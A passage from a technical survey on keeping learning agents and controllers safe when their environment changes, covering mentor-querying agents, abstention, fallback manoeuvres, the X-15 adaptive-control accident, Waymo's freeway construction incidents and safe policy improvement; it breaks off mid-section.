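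### Mixing old values with a fresh search

Pettet and colleagues don't plan for the worst at all. Their policy-augmented search combines the old policy's action values, $Q_{\text{old}}$, with values $G$ from a new tree search, and picks the action that maximizes

$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,G(s,a)$$

The old values are outdated, and the new ones are noisy if the search has little time. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on the old values.

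After the spill, the robot's old values are 4.6 for the ledge and 4 for the detour. If someone enters the 10% risk into its model, an accurate search values the ledge at −35 and the detour at 4, and the mixture favours the detour at any $\alpha$ up to 0.98. If the risk has risen only to 1.2%, the search values the ledge at 3.6, and any $\alpha$ above about 0.42 keeps the robot on it, at a loss of 0.4 points per trip. The old values therefore delay a switch most when the loss is small. However, the method can't help until the robot discovers the spill.

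The mixture can perform much better than either part alone. When Pettet and colleagues raised gravity in CartPole from 9.8 to 50 m/s², the old policy kept the pole up for 22 steps, search alone for 779 ± 45, and the mixture for the full 2,500. On the frozen lake at $p = 1/3$, the old policy succeeded 12% of the time, search alone 87%, and the mixture 94%. However, the mixture scored the same as search alone in slippery cliff walking and matched the old policy in a simulated moon landing, so in those two tasks it apparently just used the better of its two parts.

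To choose $\alpha$, the agent tries several values in short simulations, which took about 80 seconds in the CartPole tests. Pettet and colleagues also offer a guarantee. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the old values, $\delta$ the largest error in the search's values, and $\psi$ the gap in value between the best action and the runner-up in the new environment. The mixture picks the best action if

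$$\alpha\epsilon + (1-\alpha)\delta \le \frac{\psi}{2}$$

The agent doesn't know $\psi$, so the condition uses $\psi_0 + 2\epsilon$ instead, where $\psi_0$ is the same gap in the old environment. This is a mistake, because $\psi_0 + 2\epsilon$ is the largest the new gap could be and a guarantee needs the smallest, $\psi_0 - 2\epsilon$. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition becomes $\epsilon \le \psi_0/2 + \epsilon$, which is always true, so the outdated policy would be optimal after any change. Using the smallest gap gives $\epsilon \le \psi_0/2 - \epsilon$, which requires the old gap to be at least four times the error.

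### Later worst-case planners

In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) modify Monte Carlo tree search to assume the worst model within a fixed distance of the one it was given. They prove that the modified search's value estimates converge at the same rate as those of ordinary Monte Carlo tree search.

In one test, a gambler has to reach a target sum through a series of bets. A planner that uses ordinary search and assumes at least even odds tends to stake everything on one large bet, which fails badly when the true odds are lower. The worst-case planner makes smaller bets and keeps some money for later.

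Another test used the frozen lake, with planners that assumed a 30% chance of slipping. The best planner that prepared for the worst case reached the goal in 58% of episodes when the true chance was 10%, against 15% for ordinary search. The rates were 32% and 10% when the true chance was 30%, as assumed, and 20% and 7% when it was 50%. Since worst-case planning was about three times as successful even with a correct model, most of its advantage can't come from coping with a wrong one. Ordinary search was also a weak baseline, as it reached the goal in only 10% of episodes under the conditions it had planned for.

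Dam and colleagues set the permitted distance by hand, as Luo and colleagues did with their thresholds. Dam and colleagues also call their framework "overly conservative". A less extreme approach gives bad outcomes extra weight without assuming the worst. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) does this with proofs of convergence. However, "non-stationary" in its analysis refers to value estimates that shift inside a search tree, not to changes in the world.

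Other recent work focuses on what the agent can reuse from earlier experience. *Lipschitz Lifelong Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mastering Non-Stationary Tasks* (2025) transfers knowledge between searches when an agent faces a series of different tasks. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent starts from a deliberately pessimistic policy and extends it as its model improves. The model learns from all the data collected so far, so after a spill it would still learn from the dry crossings. The method also assumes that the starting policy is safe, which may no longer be true after the environment changes.

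### When caution stops the learning

Control engineers have known since the 1960s that a controller can be too cautious to learn. Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" for the problem of steering a system while learning how it responds. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), Feldbaum argued that a good control action needs both probing, to learn about the system, and caution, to keep it stable. A controller that probes too much will control the system poorly.

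Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show how caution can end learning altogether. A simple version of their example is a robot that has drifted a distance $x$ from the middle of a corridor. It gives a steering command $u$, and its next position is

$$x' = x + b\,u + \text{noise}$$

The robot doesn't know $b$, the strength of its steering. Its estimate has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A controller that simply trusts the mean uses $u = -x/\mu$. One that minimizes the expected squared distance from the middle after the next step uses

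$$u = -\frac{\mu x}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the robot is 10 cm off centre, with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 9$. The trusting controller gives a command of −10. Leaving the noise aside, the robot's expected squared distance from the centre after the step is 900, compared with 100 if the controller had done nothing. Klenske and Hennig note that such controllers often overshoot badly after a change in the system. The cautious controller gives a command of −1, which gives an expected squared distance of 90.

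The cautious controller also learns less. If the noise has variance $Q$, the variance of the estimate after the step is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma^2 Q}{u^2\sigma^2 + Q}$$

With $Q = 100$, the trusting controller's variance drops from 9 to 0.9, while the cautious controller's drops only to 8.3. If the variance had started at 99, the cautious command would have been −0.1 and the variance would have dropped only to 98. The robot hardly steers, so it learns almost nothing about its steering and remains cautious at the next step. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

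The cautious command is best if only the next step matters. To account for the benefit of probing, the controller has to plan at least two steps ahead and include the better second command that the first would make possible. Even for this one-line system, no closed formula exists for the best first command, so engineers use approximations, such as adding small test signals.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an explicit solution for a limited class of linear systems in which only the effect of the control is unknown. The controller adds a random component to its commands while it has little data, then acts on its best estimate once it has enough. The solution assumes that the system stays the same. Random commands are also a bad way to learn about steering on a ledge, although they are reasonable in a wide corridor.

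Doing nothing is sometimes a useful safeguard. The controller in *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee* (2021) can stop acting for a while to keep a badly learned rule from destabilizing the system. This works because the system settles by itself. It would not work for a pole balanced on a cart, which would fall over without control.

Worst-case planners can fall into the same trap. The adaptive planner does not value actions for the information they would provide. Its search includes an exploration bonus, but that affects only which futures it simulates, not which risks it takes in the world. On the test grids, the agent still gathers data because slips carry it into new squares. But the robot on the detour collects no data about the ledge, so it never becomes less cautious about it.

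Whether the robot should go back and check depends on how many trips it has left. Suppose the ledge is equally likely to be wet or dry. A crossing then earns about 19 points less on average than the detour. If the ledge is dry, the robot gains 0.6 points on every later trip. Even if a single crossing showed whether the ledge was dry, and someone repaired the robot after a fall, the robot would need 64 more trips to recover the expected loss.

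## Asking for help, abstaining and falling back

The robot could ask someone who knows whether the ledge is wet instead of testing it. Theorists call this person or system a mentor. The mentor tells or shows the robot what to do, so the robot can learn about a danger without running into it. The difficulty is deciding when to ask, because a mentor who has to answer at every step could just as easily control the robot directly.

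### Letting the mentor explore

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that endless exploration eventually leads to disaster, and proposes an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns a probability to every computable environment and to each policy the mentor might be following. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under these beliefs. Otherwise it hands control to the mentor and updates its beliefs from what the mentor does and what happens next.

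Mentee is more likely to hand over when it expects to learn more. Let $V_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control, measured by how far its beliefs would shift. Mentee turns each of these forecasts into a probability, the smaller of 1 and $\eta V_{m,k}/m$, where $\eta$ sets how readily it asks. Let $q_m$ be the average of the latest $m$ such probabilities for stretches of $m$ steps. The overall probability of handing over is then

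$$\beta = \frac{q_1}{1\cdot 2} + \frac{q_2}{2\cdot 3} + \frac{q_3}{3\cdot 4} + \dots$$

Half the weight goes to single steps and the rest to longer stretches. The formula includes forecasts from a few steps ago, so the probability stays up during a stretch and the mentor has a chance to finish something that takes several steps.

An agent that looks for information on its own may go to the ledge to test its wheels. Mentee would instead hand control to its mentor, who would take the detour if they knew about the spill. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also see an advantage in having the mentor act rather than only veto bad actions. A mentor may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

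They prove two guarantees, which hold with probability 1 if Mentee's initial beliefs allow for the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and if it discounts future rewards in the usual way:

$$\beta \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\left(V^{\text{Mentee}}(h) - V^{\text{mentor}}(h)\right) \ge 0$$

Mentee is guaranteed to ask its mentor for help less and less, and eventually to do at least as well as the mentor. The first guarantee holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, and if it kept asking at more than some fixed rate, it would have to learn an infinite amount. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach it, Mentee can predict how well the mentor's policy would do. If its own policy did worse, Mentee would change it.

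Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a 10×10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than this mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

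However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter admit that it could still destroy itself while exploiting, if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. For example, it might walk onto a wet ledge that it believes is dry. The second guarantee also has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. It compares the two policies from Mentee's present history, so a wrecked Mentee counts as doing as well as its mentor would from there. And although the computable environments include ones that change, both guarantees hold only in the limit, and Mentee may rarely be asking for help by the time a late change comes.

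### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds survival into the agent's objective. In each round $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, whose policy $\pi^m$ is fixed. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

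Regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Total regret has to shrink towards zero here as the planned run gets longer, so that an agent whose mentor would survive with 99% probability has nearly the same chance of surviving. The usual goal of sublinear regret is too weak to ensure this.

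The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new situation, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

In a situation $x$, using the mentor's answer for a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as using the right answer for $x$. For example, if the mentor has approved a speed for a walkway two metres wide, the same speed is probably about as safe on one 1.9 metres wide.

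Even so, an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to fail in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk each time is only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 0.001%, while the mentor would be certain to survive.

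This construction needs a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The outlook is much better if the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension $d$, which means that a learner told the right answer after every guess needs to make at most $d$ mistakes. A finite VC dimension is a weaker requirement, and it is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in any narrow range. An example of this second kind of class is "Slow down if the floor is more slippery than some fixed level", where only the level is unknown.

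For such classes, the agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, checks with the mentor at random times, and reduces the weights of the policies that disagreed. It normally follows a policy drawn according to these weights. Before acting, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended the action that policy proposes. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor instead. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance rule keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. When $n$ numbers describe each situation, regret shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks also goes to zero.

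### When actions change what comes next

In that model, the agent is judged on the situations it meets. The 2025 study by Plaut and colleagues that introduced the Heaven or Hell example extended the result to decision processes in which actions determine the next state, some states are inescapable and nobody resets the agent. The mentor and the agent start from the same state and run separately, so an agent that ends up in Hell while its mentor reaches Heaven has very large regret. Comparing separate runs in this way closes the loophole in Mentee's second guarantee.

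The assumption of local generalization now also covers transitions. If the agent uses the mentor's answer for a similar state, the probabilities of the next states may change by at most $L$ times the distance. The proof then builds up the result in three reductions:

1. It takes a learner that hears the right answer every time, and has it ask at random in only about $k$ of the $T$ steps. If the original learner's regret is at most $R(k)$ over $k$ steps, the new one's is at most $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ over $T$ steps.
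2. It adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar states. If the threshold distance is $\varepsilon$, each mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe.
3. It shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent can lose reward by reaching worse states than the mentor or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Together, these losses are at most $T+1$ times the bound on catastrophe.

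The last step works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour has to be safe under every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the assumption. Under one such definition, any move into a state from which the mentor would earn less is a catastrophe. Avoiding accidents alone would not be enough, because a robot that never moves avoids most of them and earns nothing.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, apart from constants and logarithms. The share of steps with a question is then about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which falls to 10% after $10^{2n+2}$ steps. That is 10,000 steps if one number describes the state ($n = 1$), a million for two numbers, and $10^{22}$ for ten. At one step per second, $10^{22}$ steps would take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. The agent asks so many questions because it has to cover the whole space of states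 with them. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data to reduce the number of questions, and they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure distances between states perfectly.

### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut's agent, whose limits appeared in the discussion of catastrophe, has no mentor. It either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to its old policy for a reward of at most 1. The algorithm always abstains outside a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the familiar point. It divides this region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$.

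In each bin, the agent tracks the average reward $\hat\mu$ from committing there, with a margin of error $\gamma$ that shrinks as it commits more often. It stops committing in a bin once

$$\hat\mu + \gamma + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

The last term allows for differences within the bin. Inside the trusted region, the agent keeps committing until the evidence shows that committing is harmful. This is tolerable because the size of the region limits the expected loss. With 1,000 rounds, one dimension and $L = 1$, the radius is about 6.9, and no commitment there can have an expected loss of more than about 7 points.

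If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr\big(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards. Both terms grow more slowly than $T$. The first covers learning inside the region, and the second is what Liaw and Plaut call "the price of caution": the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. If the chance of a distance of at least $R$ is $1/R$, the agent abstains outside the region in about 7% of a million rounds and could miss up to 72,000 points.

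The bound is informative only for very long runs. With one dimension, $L + \sigma^2 = 1$ and a constant factor of 1, the first term drops below $T$ only after about 24 million rounds. Before that, the bound doesn't guarantee less regret than never committing. The radius grows with the length of the run, because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a loss. That reasoning suits an agent that can lose a lot of money in one round and carry on, but not a robot that a single fall can destroy. Liaw and Plaut point out that their model has no trap states.

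### A familiar fork with a new danger

Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the payoffs vary from round to round but keep the mentor's policy fixed. A mentor who doesn't know about the spill will still tell the robot to take the ledge at the fork. The robot follows this advice and falls off. The guarantee still holds, because the robot did exactly what its mentor would do and so has zero regret.

Suppose instead that the mentor has seen the spill and would now say "take the detour." The robot's description of the fork hasn't changed and it already has an answer for that situation, so the distance rule doesn't make it ask. It can get the new advice only through the random checks. In the concrete version of the 2025 algorithm, each check divides by about 2.7 the weight of every policy whose answer differed from the mentor's. If the mentor chose the ledge in 100 earlier checks at the fork, it takes about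 100 new ones to cancel them. If the robot checks on 10% of visits, that means about 1,000 more visits.

The abstaining agent has a similar problem. If committing on the ledge earned an average of 0.5 points over 1,000 attempts and now loses 0.5 each time, the agent needs more than 1,000 bad results before it stops. Once it stops committing in a bin, it never tries again, even if someone mops the floor.

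*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert after its tasks have changed. The 19 test environments included mazes, video games and a simulated robotic arm. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more elaborate methods in several of them. In 10 of the 19, methods that asked when the agent's network had no strong preference among its actions did clearly better than a method that asked when it detected unfamiliar inputs.

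Neither signal would help at the spill, because the fork looks familiar and the robot's network strongly prefers the ledge. The robot could add the recent slipping of its wheels to its description of the situation, so that a fork reached over a wet corridor would count as unfamiliar. This works if the wheels slip before the robot reaches the ledge. But it also adds a dimension, so by the calculation above the robot would take 100 times as many steps to reach the point where it asks for help only 10% of the time.

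### When the mentor is wrong or late

The experts in those tests had trained on the new tasks until they were good at them. But after a real change, the mentor may have to learn about it too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies a simpler kind of unreliability, in which the task stays the same but the expert gets tired or distracted. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning.

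One system uses the time and an expert's recent record when deciding whether to classify an image itself or pass it to the expert. In a test with experts simulated from the way real annotators' accuracy drifted, it raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain. Without information about the expert's recent answers, it still reached 93.3%, so most of the gain came from a pattern of fatigue that the system had learned in training. A mentor whose knowledge has just become outdated follows no such pattern, so feedback on the mentor's recent answers would matter more.

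But the system learns whether the expert was right only in the cases it passes to the expert. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely asks can't detect when the expert recovers. It also can't detect when the expert gets worse. This conflicts with the aim of Mentee and of Plaut and colleagues' agents, which are designed to ask less and less. In a changing environment, an agent needs to keep asking some questions just to check the expert, and it needs another source, such as a slip sensor, to check the answers against.

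Help can also come too late. Plaut and colleagues assume in their models that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres while a remote operator takes five seconds to answer. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) treats an expert's availability and accuracy as varying with workload and fatigue. A change in the environment can itself create the workload. If a spill makes 100 robots ask at once and one mentor needs 30 seconds for each, the last robot waits 50 minutes and needs something safe to do in the meantime.

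### What a fallback has to do

In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining is always safe. But a car that stops steering at speed will leave the road, and a pump that stops delivering a drug may harm a patient who depends on it. Such systems need a fallback action that someone has designed and tested.

Engineers who work on automated vehicles distinguish the safe state from the manoeuvre used to reach it. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. A vehicle may need to stop for reasons such as a mechanical breakdown or a human driver not responding to a request to take over. It reaches the condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane.

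The best manoeuvre depends on the situation and on what has failed. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might stop at once. Draft UN text on automated driving, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also mentions leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot, but doesn't prescribe any one of these. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop in the lane.

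A vehicle needs several fallbacks because the fault that forces it to fall back may also rule some of them out. For example, a vehicle that can't see the lane beside it can't safely reach the hard shoulder. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for this reason.

A vehicle may have to stop because a change in the environment has taken it outside its operational design domain, the range of conditions its designers planned for. But BSI's *minimal risk manoeuvre* (2023) requires the stopping manoeuvre to stay within that domain. If the domain excludes ice, the car has to begin its stop before it reaches the ice, while its brakes still work as its designers assumed. A fallback that starts only when the wheels slip may be outside the conditions in which it was shown to be safe.

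The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses this timing problem in control systems. A complex controller, which may be a learned policy, normally runs the machine, and a much simpler backup that engineers can analyse thoroughly can take over. A switch chooses between them using the backup's recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. The complex controller stays in charge only as long as nothing it could do before the next check would take the machine out of that region.

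The backup can take over without a diagnosis of why the complex controller is failing, and it doesn't share the learned policy's mistakes. But engineers calculate its recoverable region from a model of the machine and its surroundings, and that model can become outdated too. Suppose the robot rolls towards the edge of a loading dock at 1 metre per second, and its backup controller simply brakes. On a dry floor it slows by 2.5 metres per second every second and stops within 20 centimetres, so switching to the backup half a metre from the edge seems safe. On a wet floor it slows by only 0.5 metres per second every second and needs a full metre to stop. Even though the switch works as designed, the robot goes over the edge at about 0.7 metres per second while still braking. To prevent this, engineers have to calculate the region for the most slippery floor the robot might encounter, so that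 it always starts braking at least a metre from the edge, even on a dry floor.

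## Aircraft, cars, medical treatment and building control

A backup controller designed for the most slippery floor brakes too early on a dry one. Aircraft designers in the 1950s faced the same problem. Moving a control surface turns an aircraft sharply in dense air and hardly at all near the edge of space, so no single controller setting suited a plane that flew through both. The US Air Force paid for a control system that would adjust itself in flight, and test pilots flew it on the X-15 rocket plane.

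### A control system that searched for its own limit

Only one of the three X-15s carried the adaptive system. It compared the rotation rate the pilot commanded with the actual rate, and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The gain is the constant of proportionality. If the gain is too low, the plane responds weakly, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots in the opposite direction from the last and the oscillation grows.

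The best gain depended on the air, which the system didn't measure. Instead, as NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes, it raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, and then kept the oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later rebuilt the system in a simulation. They write the quantity that controlled the gain as

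$$y = |G\,\delta| - k$$

Here $\delta$ is the system's command to the control surfaces, $G$ is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and $k$ is the permitted size of the oscillation. The gain fell when $y$ was positive and rose when $y$ was negative.

Raising the gain was a form of exploration, because it was partly a way to find the limit. The system did this repeatedly throughout every flight, and each trial was reversible as long as the gain came down before the oscillation grew.

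For most of the programme this worked well. The system flew 65 times, as high as 354,200 feet. Its designers didn't need accurate knowledge of the plane's aerodynamics. It helped most during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. In a simulator, it also kept the plane flyable after engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot couldn't control the plane unaided.

But the oscillation was an unreliable warning sign, because electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own commands could produce signals at the same frequencies and so lower the gain when the plane needed it high. On one flight, noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the plane in thin air.

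The opposite error, too high a gain, was more dangerous. The mechanical linkages had some slack, so small commands moved nothing and caused no oscillation. The gain then drifted above the safe limit, and the next real movement set off brief shaking. Engineers nearly eliminated the shaking by limiting the actuators' speed, and they also made the gain drop faster. Large commands caused a similar problem in flight, because they saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and on two flights the pitch corrections used up all their available movement, so the pilot briefly couldn't control roll.

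### The loss of November 1967

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the plane's last flight, on November 15, 1967. One minute after release, a motor in an experiment on the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The pilot, Michael Adams, reported two malfunction lights and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers acknowledged the lights but kept telling him the flight looked good. Meanwhile the nose drifted to one side, and near the top of the climb Adams switched to manual control of the steering rockets.

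Just under four minutes after release, Adams reported that the plane was in a spin. It came out of the spin half a minute later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could move. The plane broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

A gain that suits thin air is too high for dense air, so during descent the old setting becomes unsuitable within seconds. NASA had already recorded that the gain came down late during re-entry, and the system was known to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the plane to the forces from this oscillation. They think Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the system when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. This fallback depended on an overloaded pilot remembering to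 disengage the system.

They also find causes unrelated to adaptation. Nobody had tested the wingtip experiment under flight conditions, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear malfunctions. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise describes electrical, instrument and control failures that affected one another and the pilot's decisions.

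Dydek and colleagues put more of the blame on the adaptive design. In their simulation, one tail surface suddenly lost 80% of its effect. The rebuilt system then went through a similar sideways drift, dive and oscillation, while a modern adaptive controller completed the flight. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers, which is a much broader claim than one simulated failure can support. They chose the 80% loss as a possible effect of the electrical fault and designed the modern controller to handle this kind of loss. The simulated plane with the rebuilt system also never recovered from the spin, although the real plane did.

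The safety record doesn't settle the question either. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes that accident as the only one in aerospace flight to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The adaptive X-15 had one fatal accident in 65 flights, and the other two X-15s had none in 134. But if all 199 flights had been equally dangerous, a single fatal accident would still have happened to the adaptive plane about one time in three.

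### Bursting

Control engineers later studied a related failure called bursting, in which a controller works well for a long time, fails briefly, and then recovers. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* treats it as a warning about imperfect learning. Bursting happens because a controller can measure its performance error, the gap between what it predicted and what happened, but not its learning error, the gap between its estimates and the true values. The learning error can be large even when the performance error is zero.

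Suppose a robot predicts its stopping distance in centimetres as

$$d = \theta_1 v + \theta_2 m$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $m$ is its load in kilograms. The true values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are both 10. If the robot always travels at 1 m/s with a 1 kg load, it always stops in 20 cm. Estimates of 30 and −10 also give 20 cm, as does any other pair that adds up to 20. Small measurement errors can therefore push the estimates slowly along this line of pairs without making the predictions noticeably worse.

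Then someone loads 3 kg. The true stopping distance is 40 cm, but the drifted estimates predict zero, so the robot brakes too late. The large error gives the robot the information that it had not gathered by experiment, so its estimates improve and it regains control.

The estimates are guaranteed to reach the true values only if the inputs keep varying enough to tell the parameters apart, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. A designer can create this variation with test signals, which are a form of exploration and carry its risks. The usual fixes stop the estimates from drifting without limit, but *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022) notes that they don't guarantee quick convergence to the true values unless the inputs vary enough.

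A newer approach updates only the parts of an estimate that the data can determine. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves that the error in those parts shrinks exponentially to zero, while the rest of the estimate stays unchanged. For the robot, the sum of the two parameters would become correct and the difference between them would stay where it started. This prevents the drift, but it doesn't correct a difference that was wrong at the start or became outdated later.

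The slack in the X-15's linkages had a similar effect. While nothing moved, the control system got no evidence that its gain was too high, and it got that evidence only when the shaking began. But the system adjusted a gain without estimating the plane's parameters, so the case resembles bursting but isn't a documented example of it.

### Driverless cars at a construction closure

On November 5, 2026, three driverless cars from the robotaxi company Waymo entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US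 freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had allowed these rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

A closure changes which actions are safe on a road that the cars may have driven many times. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the cars entered closed roads to learn something. Their entries look more like confident mistakes, which limits on exploration don't prevent. Three cars made the same mistake at a single closure, which is a risk for any fleet whose cars run the same software.

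Waymo had already tried to correct the problem. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, its cars drove into active construction zones in May, and new restrictions and corrective actions followed. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The department issued its November order partly because the incursions had continued. A correction may cover the closures engineers have already seen but miss the next one, which can have different signs, barriers and lane markings.

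Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. This is weak evidence of safety, because a small number of incidents can all end well by luck. If each car had had a 50% chance of hitting something in the closure, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance of all three getting through without a collision.

Waymo's overall record is much stronger. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per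 million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles.

These averages are compatible with the ban, because an average over all miles barely reflects performance in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in 10,000 ran through a construction closure, and the cars crashed there at ten times the human average. In 270 million miles, this would add about one crash to a total of roughly 350. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that caution is also warranted because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

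Officials can also tell a fleet about a danger directly, so the cars don't have to recognise it. Sierra Daily News describes California rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary "do not enter" zone for driverless cars. Cars already inside must leave. If a fleet obeys, the detection delay is the time an official takes to send the notice. But the rules are for public safety incidents, so they may not cover ordinary overnight roadworks.

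### Changing a treatment without making it worse

A doctor who considers replacing a patient's treatment wants to know that the new one won't be worse, even though the patient may be changing. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, turned this into an early formal test for learning systems. Let $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ be the existing policy, such as the doctor's original prescription, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the policy that the algorithm returns after studying the data from $k$ past episodes. Let $\rho(\pi, i)$ be the performance of policy $\pi$ in episode $i$. The requirement is

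$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}}, k+\delta) \ge \rho(\pi_{\text{safe}}, k+\delta)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The algorithm compares policies on a future episode, $k+\delta$, because a policy that would have done better last month may do worse next month. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it may deploy a worse policy at most 5% of the time.

The method works as follows:

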